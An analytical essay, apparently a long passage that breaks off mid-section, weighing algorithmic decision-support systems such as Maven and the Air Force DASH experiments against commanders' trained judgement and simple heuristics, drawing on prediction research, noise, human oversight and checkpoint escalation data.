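# Algorithmic recommendations in military decisions: human checking and the risk of standardised judgement

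## How commanders decide, and what the software recommends

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers a commander assessments, ranked options or a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, mark possible targets in images, match weapons to targets and propose plans. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the U.S. Department of Defense. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a period in which the United States went to war with Iran.

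The spread of this software has revived an old dispute about how far commanders should rely on procedure. A standardised algorithmic decision is made by applying one fixed computational procedure to every case, whoever is in command. Officers also use trained judgement, and often heuristics, which are rules of thumb that use a few cues and ignore the rest.

### Planning with a staff, and deciding without one

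The U.S. Army's doctrine on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), describes two approaches to making decisions. In the analytic approach, a commander and staff generate several solutions, compare them against set criteria and choose the best. The Army mainly does this through the military decision-making process. The staff first works out what the higher commander wants, what forces and time are available, and what the enemy may do (mission analysis). It then develops several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission. Staff officers play each option through against the enemy's likely responses (wargaming) and compare the results. The commander approves one, and the staff turns it into an order. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* and the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)* teach nearly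 the same sequence for operations that involve several services. *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Rolls, 2020), a thesis by a Canadian major, compares the planning procedures of Canada's major allies and finds that they all plan in a similar way.

All this takes time, and staffs do not always do it well. Kuczynski's *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023) introduced an Army handbook meant to reverse the poor planning that observers had seen at the Army's training centres. In a long battle, the staff has to repeat the work continuously. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (large-scale combat operations) shows how a division fits it into the day. The staff reassesses the mission at an update meeting, develops courses of action in a working group, gets one approved at a further briefing, and sends it out in a short daily order.

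The other approach is intuitive. An experienced commander recognises the pattern of a situation and settles on an acceptable course of action without comparing several, and often cannot explain how. In one of Rolls's examples, General Patton and his staff took an hour and a quarter in December 1944 to plan three alternative lines of attack into the German advance in the Ardennes. In another, a Marine colonel in Iraq in 2003 set 5,000 Marines and 1,000 vehicles moving with an eighty-one-word radio order, given ninety minutes before the attack. Rolls's examples are all successes, chosen to open an argument for teaching intuitive planning, so they show that fast decisions can work but not how often they do.

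Army doctrine recommends that commanders blend approaches to decision-making and, where time permits, have the staff check that an intuitive decision is feasible, acceptable and suitable. The commander alone is accountable for the result, whatever the method.

Decision-support software is used to develop and compare options, the steps that take the staff longest. The Army reserves the analytic approach for slower moments largely because it takes so long, and software that ranks options in minutes weakens that reason. But under Army doctrine, the approach also requires a great deal of information and clear criteria for judging the options. Somebody still has to provide the data and set the criteria, however fast the software is.

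### One recommendation, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a vehicle that might be a missile launcher. Maven combines the video with satellite images, radar returns, intercepted communications, maps and written reports. U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Some sources are live, while others are databases that people compiled earlier and may not have updated. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives a failure to update a database as the most likely reason a U.S. missile hit a school in Minab.

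A computer-vision model scans the video and draws a labelled yellow box on the analyst's screen around any shape that resembles the launchers in its training images. The analyst then confirms or rejects the label. This is the first time a person intervenes during the operation, but people have already shaped the result by placing the sensors, choosing the training images and setting how close the resemblance must be before a box appears. That last setting is an example of an analytic parameter, meaning a threshold, weight, time window or assumption that shapes the output. Lowering the threshold makes the model mark more launchers, but also mislabel more lorries as launchers.

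If the label stands, the vehicle becomes a candidate target. Soldiers then have to establish its exact location, whether they may lawfully attack it and how urgent it is. Klare reports that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Another algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Each resulting course of action specifies the direction of attack and the munition. A person selects one, and a request goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, drones or satellites film the damage, analysts assess it, and the system can draw up a new list.

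The U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did much to develop Maven, has rehearsed the whole process from detection to strike with live weapons. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes one exercise in which a detection tool found training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada. A central cell passed targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired on them, and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs in North Carolina. The corps also put targets through its separate review for sensitive cases within two hours.

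People therefore have at least three chances to stop a bad recommendation during the operation: when they check the label, pick the option and approve the strike. How likely they are to catch it each time depends on what they can see. The approving commander may see a location, a label and a ranked list of weapons, but not the forty frames in which the model failed to find a launcher.

Human approval also separates decision support from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The same vision model could serve in both, but a decision-support system sends the model's output to a person who may reject it, rather than directly to the weapon. This distinction is clear in principle but becomes less so as software takes over more of the steps leading to the decision. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur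 Holland Michel that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned and published with its own observations, describes systems that combine several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single output, leaving the user to approve or reject a finished plan.

### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

Three kinds of software can contribute to a single recommendation, and they go wrong in different ways.

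Fixed-rule software follows instructions that programmers wrote out, and it always gives the same output for the same input. A program that calculates which aircraft have enough fuel to reach a target could work this way. The U.S. Army counts movement rates, fuel consumption and the effects of weapons among the parts of war that people can calculate. An officer can follow a fixed-rule program line by line, but according to the ICRC, such software is of limited use in situations with unknowns that nobody can write into a rule.

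Statistical models trained on data work by resemblance. The vision model derives its own definition of a missile launcher from labelled examples and scores how well a new image matches it. It can therefore handle images that no programmer foresaw, but testers cannot foresee every way it might fail. The ICRC adds that an enemy will try to make the training data obsolete by behaving differently. Changes in the weather can also make the data obsolete. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm was performing less well as conditions changed and had the developers improve it, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

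Language models, which learn from very large collections of text and generate text, let Maven analysts ask questions in ordinary language, search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A former technology chief of the Maven programme, cited by CSIS, said that they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. Intentions are harder to verify than vehicles detected in a video, because an analyst can check a vehicle against another image but seldom has anything to check an intention against. In a separate report on decision support for commanders, CSET warns that language models may present false information with confidence, produce made-up justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

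The language model in the software can also change. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its suppliers to remove it. Klare reports that the Pentagon has turned to OpenAI and others instead. Officers may soon use a familiar screen with a different model behind it, and what they have learned about the old model's mistakes may no longer apply.

### What is in use, and the claim about 20 people

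Maven has become routine across the American forces. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that an October 2026 agreement lets every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, use it. The Marines also file their situation reports through Maven, and much of its use is unrelated to bombing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists systems used by other armed forces, including Israel's Gospel and Lavender. The Israeli military has used these in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and to search databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think that this was probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important decision was the choice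 of that confidence level, made before any particular name came up. Kahn and colleagues also list Ukraine's Delta, which combines data from battlefield sensors, lets soldiers query them and offers recommendations.

The most repeated claim for Maven is that it saves manpower. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history. The corps used roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. CSIS quotes the passage as the most striking public measure of what Maven adds.

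The comparison calls for caution because the 20 people were working in exercises, while the 2,000 were fighting a war. Probasco drew on interviews with unnamed members of the corps, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one development exercise. She does not give the speed or accuracy on which "matched" is based, and she explains that details of how the Army uses the system are not suitable for publication. The two headcounts may not cover the same things, since 20 is the size of a cell and 2,000 is the staff from which a cell benefitted. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco's study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but the hundredfold difference in this passage is in the number of people. Software that gathers data from many systems could plausibly save a great deal of labour, but the ratio of one to a hundred is an insider estimate that outsiders cannot check.

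Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Figures from the war with Iran also measure output. Officials credit Maven with helping U.S. forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and 13,000 in 38 days. Neither number shows what share of strikes hit what the commander meant to hit, or what would have happened without the software. Public evidence on civilian harm is thin and does not support the hope that AI targeting reduces it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

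### Oversight, validation and misplaced trust

Human oversight is a person's authority and practical ability to question, change or stop what a system recommends. Commanders have the authority by rank, but the practical ability is harder to secure. According to the ICRC, it requires, among other things, an understanding of the system's limits, time to deliberate, another source to check the output against, and the freedom to disregard it. An officer who has full power to refuse a recommendation, but only a few seconds and one screen to judge it by, has little practical ability to oversee the system.

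Validation means checking that a recommendation, and the system behind it, is fit for the decision at hand. Engineers can test the system in advance, but only the people on the spot can establish whether a recommendation suits the decision they face. CSET proposes that commanders set when, where and in what circumstances their units may use a system, and that units renew their certification regularly.

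Officers can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias is following a system's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. An officer might approve a strike on a bus the system has mislabelled, or overlook a real launcher it did not flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Their study tested West Point cadets for both faults, and they argue that correcting one need not produce the other.

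### Four positions

Supporters of standardisation argue that one tested procedure, applied to every case, will produce better and more consistent decisions than officers who each weigh the evidence in their own way. Defenders of trained judgement reply that war offers too little reliable data and too many surprises, and that an experienced officer with a good rule of thumb will often do as well or better. Others would accept the software's recommendations if a leader first checks the data, the settings of the analysis and the consequences of an error. The most sceptical critics argue that human approval is not enough, because the speed, volume and design of these systems can leave the person in charge with no real way to refuse a recommendation.

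## The case for standardised algorithmic decisions

Two officers who read the same reports can reach different decisions, and so can one officer before and after a night without sleep. Supporters of standardised algorithmic decisions regard much of this variation as error. Suppose two staffs face the same river and enemy with the same bridging equipment, and one judges a crossing feasible while the other judges it impossible. One of them is wrong, and the answer the commander gets depends on who was on duty. A fixed procedure would give both staffs the same answer.

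A standardised algorithm would also be easier to audit. An inspector can rerun it on last month's data, changing one input at a time to see what drove the recommendation, whereas an officer explaining a decision afterwards has to rely on memory. If the algorithm is wrong, engineers can correct it for every unit at once, but an army has to retrain its officers one by one.

All of this helps only if the procedure's answers are at least as good as the officers' own. The evidence that they usually can be comes mainly from psychology, where researchers have compared experts with formulas for almost a century.

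### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists had predicted who would succeed on parole. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as the crime, the sentence and any previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every one.

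Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gathered such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction an expert weighs the evidence mentally, while statistical prediction combines it with a formula or table. Meehl found about 20 studies, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the experts, although many of the formulas were crude. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page personal record and an interview. An equation that used only school grades and one aptitude test did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

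Grove later led a much larger review. He and Meehl summarised it in 1996, and he published it in full with four other colleagues in 2000. It covered 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, including diagnoses, parole violations, success in training and the bankruptcy of firms. The reviewers judged one method better only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% accuracy against 50%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the remaining 64.

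In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. Their experience and training made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula. The eight exceptions did not point to a field or profession in which expert judgement is reliably better, though the reviewers had hoped to find one.

Still, the record is weaker than it may sound, since the experts tied or won in just over half of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because formulas usually cost less. That is reasonable for a parole board with a checklist, but less obviously so for an army that has to pay for sensors, data links and engineers. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate.

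The psychologists' studies support using formulas to select pilots much more directly than using them to plan an attack. Armies make many predictions of the kind studied, such as which candidates will pass pilot training, and they can check thousands of these against results and adjust the formula. A commander choosing between two courses of action, however, is predicting how an enemy will respond to each, and the enemy is trying to make the prediction fail.

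Grove and Meehl argue that using both methods, as an officer might propose, does not remove the need to choose between them. They accept that people can learn from both individual cases and statistics, but someone with the facts of a single case still has to combine them, either by a formula or in the head. If the formula gives a northern crossing and the commander prefers a southern one, somebody has to decide which to follow.

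People can still contribute to standardised decisions. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were impressions of the kind that psychiatrists formed in their ordinary work, and Wittman set the weights by judgement, based on earlier studies. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatrists at their case conference, and for 85% of those who did not improve, against 49%. Experts supplied much of the material for the scale, but they were worse than the scale at combining it. A careful supporter of standardisation would therefore let analysts observe and rate, and have a procedure combine their ratings.

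### The Israeli recruit interview

Daniel Kahneman applied this idea to the Israeli army in 1955, when he was a 21-year-old lieutenant with a degree in psychology and mathematics. Until then, interviewers had chatted with each recruit for fifteen minutes and made up their minds, according to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011). Kahneman later called this procedure "almost useless" for predicting how recruits would do, in a passage of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that Business Insider quotes.

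After the army asked Kahneman to design a new interview for combat soldiers, he read Meehl's book, which had come out the year before. He told Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman* that he chose six traits, including responsibility, sociability and what he then called masculine pride. The interviewers asked factual questions about one trait and scored it before moving on to the next. They no longer had to form an overall view of how good a soldier the recruit would be.

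The interviewers hated the procedure. The army had trained these bright people to use their intuition, and one told Kahneman that he was turning them into robots. To avert what he remembered as almost a mutiny, he offered a compromise in which they would complete all six ratings as instructed, then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

A few months later, reports on the recruits' performance began to come in. The new interview predicted it much better than the old one had. Kahneman was more surprised to find that the intuitive rating at the end was as accurate as the average of the six trait ratings, and that it added information the trait ratings had missed. The army put both into the final score. Kahneman believed the army was still using the interview, with few changes, 68 years later.

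He attributed the difference to the order in which the interviewers worked. In an ordinary interview, interviewers form an impression within moments and spend the rest of the time justifying it, so the later questions add little. By scoring the traits separately first, the interviewers gathered a good deal of independent information before they formed an overall impression.

Both sides of the military dispute can use this story. Supporters of standardisation can say that intuition became useful only after the interviewers had followed a set procedure, and that it then counted as one more rating in the final score. Defenders of trained judgement can say that the interviewers noticed something the six ratings missed. The evidence is thin in either case, because Kahneman was recalling events from almost seventy years earlier and gave no accuracy figures for any of the ratings.

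His explanation still matters in practice for command. U.S. Army doctrine lets a commander decide intuitively and then has the staff check the decision if there is time. Kahneman's interviewers worked in the opposite order, and if he was right about first impressions, a staff that already knows what the commander wants may mostly look for reasons to support it. Software could reduce this risk by showing the commander separate assessments of terrain, supply and enemy strength, similar to the six ratings, or increase it by showing the top-ranked option first, which would itself create a first impression.

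### Noise and the cost of disagreement

Kahneman returned to the subject in *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), which he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Kahneman told Duke that the book recommends essentially the procedure he had used in the Israeli army: split the problem into parts, evaluate each part independently, and only then use intuition.

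The argument for taking noise seriously is partly arithmetical. Suppose several officers estimate how long a division will need to cross a river, and somebody later compares the estimates with the actual time. The average of their errors is the bias. The spread of the errors around that average, measured as a standard deviation, is the noise. Squaring every error and taking the average gives the mean squared error, a common measure of overall inaccuracy, and it always splits into two parts:

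mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each officer's error is the shared bias plus a personal deviation from it. The squared error is therefore the bias squared, plus the deviation squared, plus twice the product of the two. Because the bias is the average error across all the officers, the deviations average zero, so the product term disappears when the squared errors are averaged.

Suppose the crossing takes 10 hours. One officer estimates 6 hours and another 18, so their errors are −4 and +8. The average error is 2 hours, and each officer's error is 6 hours from that average. This gives a bias of 2, a noise of 6 and a mean squared error of 2² + 6² = 40. An algorithm always estimates 14 hours, so its bias is 4, its noise is 0 and its mean squared error is 16. The algorithm is much more accurate by this measure, despite having twice the officers' bias, because most of the officers' error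 came from disagreement.

The algorithm's error is also easier to remove. If records show that its estimates are always 4 hours too long, engineers can subtract 4. Telling the officers to subtract 2 hours removes their bias, but they still disagree with one another and still score 36. This is probably the strongest part of the case for standardisation, although it depends on having the records and on the error staying the same. An algorithm that is 4 hours too long at one river and 5 hours too short at the next is free of noise, because it always gives the same estimate for the same river, but no single correction will fix both estimates.

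Some decision-support software is itself noisy. Unlike a fixed-rule program, a language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may recommend different plans from the same data. A staff that wants consistency has to run the same case several times and see whether the recommendation changes.

Armies can also reduce noise without an algorithm. If several officers make their estimates independently and the staff averages them, the squared noise is divided by the number of officers. The average of three officers like those in the example would score 4 + 12 = 16, the same as the algorithm, and the average of four would score 13. The officers have to write down their estimates before they talk, because estimates made after hearing the colonel's figure are no longer independent. This takes several people and extra time, which a headquarters under attack may not have.

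Mean squared error is not always the right measure either. It treats early and late arrivals alike and penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. Suppose the artillery can support the crossing only if the estimate is within 3 hours of the truth. The uncorrected algorithm is always 4 hours out, so it fails every time. If the officers' errors follow a bell curve, about 36% of their estimates will be close enough, even though their mean squared error is much higher. If every division uses the same algorithm, all their estimates will be wrong by the same 4 hours.

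The numbers in this example are invented, and the case for an algorithm depends heavily on how noisy officers' judgements are. An army could measure this by giving the same problem to many officers separately and comparing their answers. If the officers mostly agree, a standard procedure has little noise to remove, and its bias matters much more.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran a series of experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that compared software directly with military staff. The second, DASH 2, took place in Las Vegas that summer. The task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one Air Force team first watched crews do this without help, and had two weeks to build software for it.

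In the DASH 2 experiment, software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone, and it was about as accurate as they were, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The experiment therefore supports the claim that the software was faster and produced more options, but not that it chose better.

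More options help a commander only up to a point. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to read them all for a single problem. The software would have to discard nearly all of them, so the commander would depend on its ranking as well as its options.

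Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the algorithm produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while the operators produced 3 in 16 minutes. That is about 120 times as fast but only about three times as many options, so he and the Department of War may have been counting different things. Claude said some of the software's options were not completely viable. For instance, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target. He blamed this partly on the short preparation time and expected that people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

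The task was harder in DASH 3, held in September 2025. American, Canadian and British personnel and the software had to produce whole courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or diverting aircraft from a damaged base, and others were more unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software could produce a plan in under a minute.

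The software appeared both faster and twice as good, but the comparison is uneven because 97% is the best tool's result and 48% is the result for the people as a group. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose seven tools each had an 80% chance of producing a valid plan, and each submitted 20 plans. The highest of the seven scores would be about 91% on average. Such luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but the typical tool may have done much worse than the best one. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

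The Air Force also judged the plans itself. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, does not say how many plans there were, what counted as a valid one, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Her figures are initial results from the organisation developing the tools, and two of them do not quite fit together. She quotes the colonel in charge, John Ohlund, as saying that the software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods, but taking 90% off 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes rather than less than one.

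Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports several qualifications from Ohlund. The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked under time pressure, with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well various weapons worked, and the people often forgot or misremembered it when they had to act. But the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. In a real operation, somebody would have to do this work before using the software, and keep doing it as the data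 changed.

Supporters could fairly reply that wars are also unfamiliar and stressful, and that junior staff will have to plan with weapons they barely know. It is a real advantage if software can supply every range and fuel figure when a tired captain cannot remember them. DASH 3 is reasonable evidence of that advantage, but much weaker evidence that software would outplan an experienced staff working on a familiar problem with its own equipment.

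The scenario also left the algorithms' handling of weather, a known weakness, largely untested. Claude's example of a bad recommendation from DASH 2 concerned cloud, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The organisers were watching for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, and Ohlund's team observed none. Breaking Defense contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the DASH 3 output as about 80% solutions, which she found useful as a starting point.

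Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use or meant to replace human planners. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in his team's model for producing an executable plan. The published DASH 3 results compare software working alone with people working alone, although the Air Force intends them to work together. To learn whether officers plan better with the software, the Air Force would have to compare the final plans of staffs with and without it, and include the time spent checking.

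### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

In a January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Secretary of War ordered all the department's components to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum sets up seven projects with tight deadlines. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for battle management and decision support at every stage from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. In 2025 a senior Pentagon official said that less than 2% of the workforce used AI, according to The War Zone.

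The memorandum ties funding to these orders. The department will decide which AI projects to fund mainly by how much people use them and how they affect missions. It will also review the budgets of exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. Commanders therefore have a reason to adopt decision-support software even if they doubt its value for their own unit.

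The secretary argues that military AI is a race in which speed wins, and that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI whose behaviour does not perfectly match what its users intend. This reasoning is rather different from Meehl's or Kahneman's, as he does not discuss variation between officers or claim that algorithms make fewer errors. He also prefers competition between small teams to central planning, so different units could end up with different tools. Two "AI-first" divisions could then get different recommendations about the same river.

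If an enemy can plan an attack in minutes, a staff that needs hours may never get to use its better plan, and the DASH results suggest that software can save most of that time. But speed helps only if enough of the software's recommendations are sound, and checking this also takes time. Kahneman could say that his interview worked only after the army had used the same procedure for months and compared the scores with how the soldiers had performed.

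The secretary's timetable makes such a comparison difficult. He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new model may correct the old one's mistakes, but it may also make new ones that a record of the old model's errors will not reveal. The department could deal with this by running every new model on the same set of past cases before giving it to commanders. Under the memorandum, however, officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and a new board can waive any requirement not set by statute.

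## The case for trained judgement and simple rules of thumb

Two psychologists supply most of the arguments against handing command decisions to complex software, and people often treat their arguments as one. Gary Klein, an American who studied fire officers and soldiers at work, argues that experts see what to do in a situation without comparing options. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German, argues that when data are scarce, a rule using two or three facts can predict better than a model using twenty. Klein's argument applies only to people with long experience, while Gigerenzer's also applies to recruits, who can learn a good rule in an afternoon.

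### Recognising the situation

Klein called his account the recognition-primed decision model. Suppose a captain is leading a supply column through a town she has patrolled for months. At ten in the morning the shops are shut and the main street is empty. She immediately recognises a pattern she has seen before an ambush, so she knows what to watch (rooftops and parked cars), what to expect next, what her goal is (getting the column off the street) and what normally works (turning down the road beside the school).

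She then imagines that action through to its end. The first lorries make the turn, but the fuel tanker is too long for the corner and blocks everything behind it. She changes the plan so that the column reverses to the last crossroads instead, imagines that too, finds nothing wrong and gives the order. If she had found a fault she could not fix, she would have gone on to the next action that occurred to her. She never lists three routes and scores them against each other, as a staff would. She also checks her reading of the situation against what she expects to see. If a funeral procession comes round the corner, the empty street has another explanation and she has to read the situation again.

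Officers often seem to decide this way. *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020) cites a study of a command exercise in which the researchers classed 60% of decision strategies as recognition-primed and only 2% as the classical comparison of options. These figures don't measure how good the decisions were.

The military case for recognition depends largely on how fast things change. Rolls describes an American armoured brigade in 1991 whose commander gave orders at 7.30 for an attack at 9.30. In those two hours, the brigade's mission, boundaries and final objective changed five times. A staff comparing courses of action would have had to start again roughly every twenty minutes. Software could redo the comparison that quickly, but it cannot use what the captain knows about her street unless somebody has recorded it as data.

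The model is also of little use to a new lieutenant, who has not yet learned the patterns it relies on. As Banks and colleagues point out, armies teach junior officers the formal planning process partly so that they have a way to make decisions until they learn those patterns.

### Why fewer facts can predict better

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that even if gathering information and computing took no effort, there would typically be a point beyond which more information and computing made predictions worse. They reject, as a general law, the usual defence that heuristics save effort at some loss of accuracy.

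Past data contain coincidences as well as real patterns. Suppose insurgents have attacked a supply route eight times, and five of the attacks happened to fall on a Tuesday. A model with many adjustable weights can match this record more closely by giving some weight to Tuesdays. If the day has nothing to do with the attacks, the model will then overestimate the risk on Tuesdays and underestimate it on other days. Statisticians call this overfitting. A rule based only on whether anyone has seen the enemy near the road cannot produce this error, although it may miss a real pattern.

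The trade-off follows the earlier formula for noise among officers, with variance in place of noise squared. Variance measures how widely a method's predictions spread when people train it on different sets of past cases. The part of the outcome that nobody could predict adds to every method's error. In an example with invented numbers, a river crossing will take 10 hours, and three divisions each train a simple rule and a complex model on their own records of earlier crossings.

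| Method and records | Three predictions (hours) | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, few records | 12, 13, 14 | 3 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Complex model, few records | 5, 10, 15 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Simple rule, many records | 13, 13, 13 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Complex model, many records | 8, 10, 12 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

With few records, the complex model's estimates are right on average but vary widely from one division to the next, so the simple rule is more accurate. More records reduce this variation but not the simple rule's 3-hour error.

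One of Gigerenzer's rules, take-the-best, predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure. An officer might use it to judge which of two bridges the enemy is more likely to have mined. She checks one clue at a time, starting with the one that has most often been right before and working down, and decides using only the first clue that differs between the bridges. If the best clue is a sighting of enemy engineers, and they were seen at only one of the bridges, she picks that bridge.

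Gigerenzer and Brighton report that across 20 sets of data, the simple rule take-the-best used an average of 2.4 facts per decision, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every fact, used 7.7. Regression matched the cases it had already seen more closely but predicted new ones less accurately. However, a review by Keller and Katsikopoulos, *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, reports a tie at 76% for the same study. It is therefore safer to claim that the simple rule did as well with about a third of the information than that it did better.

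Other comparisons in that review slightly favour complex models. In 30 classification problems, the best complex model beat the best simple rule by 82% to 78% when it had plenty of data to learn from, and by 76% to 75% when it had little. Across 51 datasets, 20 of them from the study above, the best simple rule scored between 40% and 92% depending on the problem, so a commander cannot assume that a rule will work just because it is simple.

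According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, a simple rule that counts the facts for and against without weighting them tends to do well when the outcome is hard to predict, the facts overlap and there are no more than about ten past cases for each fact. For a decision involving 14 facts, that means about 140 cases or fewer, and few armies have records of that many comparable battles. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) offers a mathematical argument that people should use fewer facts when they are less sure how far to trust what they already believe, though its tests used seven AI models rather than officers.

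### Vehicles approaching a checkpoint

A driver speeding towards a checkpoint may be a suicide attacker or a man taking his pregnant wife to hospital. According to Just Security, American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq often had a split second to decide which. Gregory (2019) reports in *Dangerous feelings* that, at one point in Iraq, an average of one civilian a day was killed or wounded at coalition checkpoints.

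Keller and Katsikopoulos studied 1,060 military reports released by WikiLeaks about vehicles approaching NATO checkpoints, convoys and patrols in Afghanistan from 2004 to 2009. In 1,053 of these incidents the people in the vehicle were harmless, and soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians. The other seven were successful suicide attacks.

The soldiers already had a rule of thumb based on a single fact, whether the driver obeyed their signals. If he did not, they nearly always moved up NATO's scale of force, from shouting to showing a weapon, firing a warning shot, disabling the vehicle and destroying it. They stopped as soon as he obeyed. The rule was quick, but it led them to threaten or shoot at over a thousand harmless vehicles and stopped none of the seven attacks. It may have worked better than these figures suggest, because soldiers wrote reports only when they had gone beyond signalling,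 and nobody could count the attackers who turned back.

A statistical model would have had almost nothing to learn from, because the seven attack reports described the damage and included little about the vehicles beyond the fact that each attacker had been alone. A model trained only on the 1,053 harmless vehicles would have labelled every vehicle harmless, and adding the seven attacks would have led it to label every lone driver an attacker.

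Keller and Katsikopoulos instead built a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can settle the decision. They took the questions from military literature and from interviews with German army instructors and combat veterans, and finished the tree before they obtained the reports.

```
Is there more than one person in the vehicle?
├── Yes: treat as civilian
└── No: does the driver obey signals to slow, stop or move aside?
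    ├── No: treat as hostile
    └── Yes: are there other signs of a threat?
        ├── Yes: treat as hostile
        └── No: treat as civilian
```

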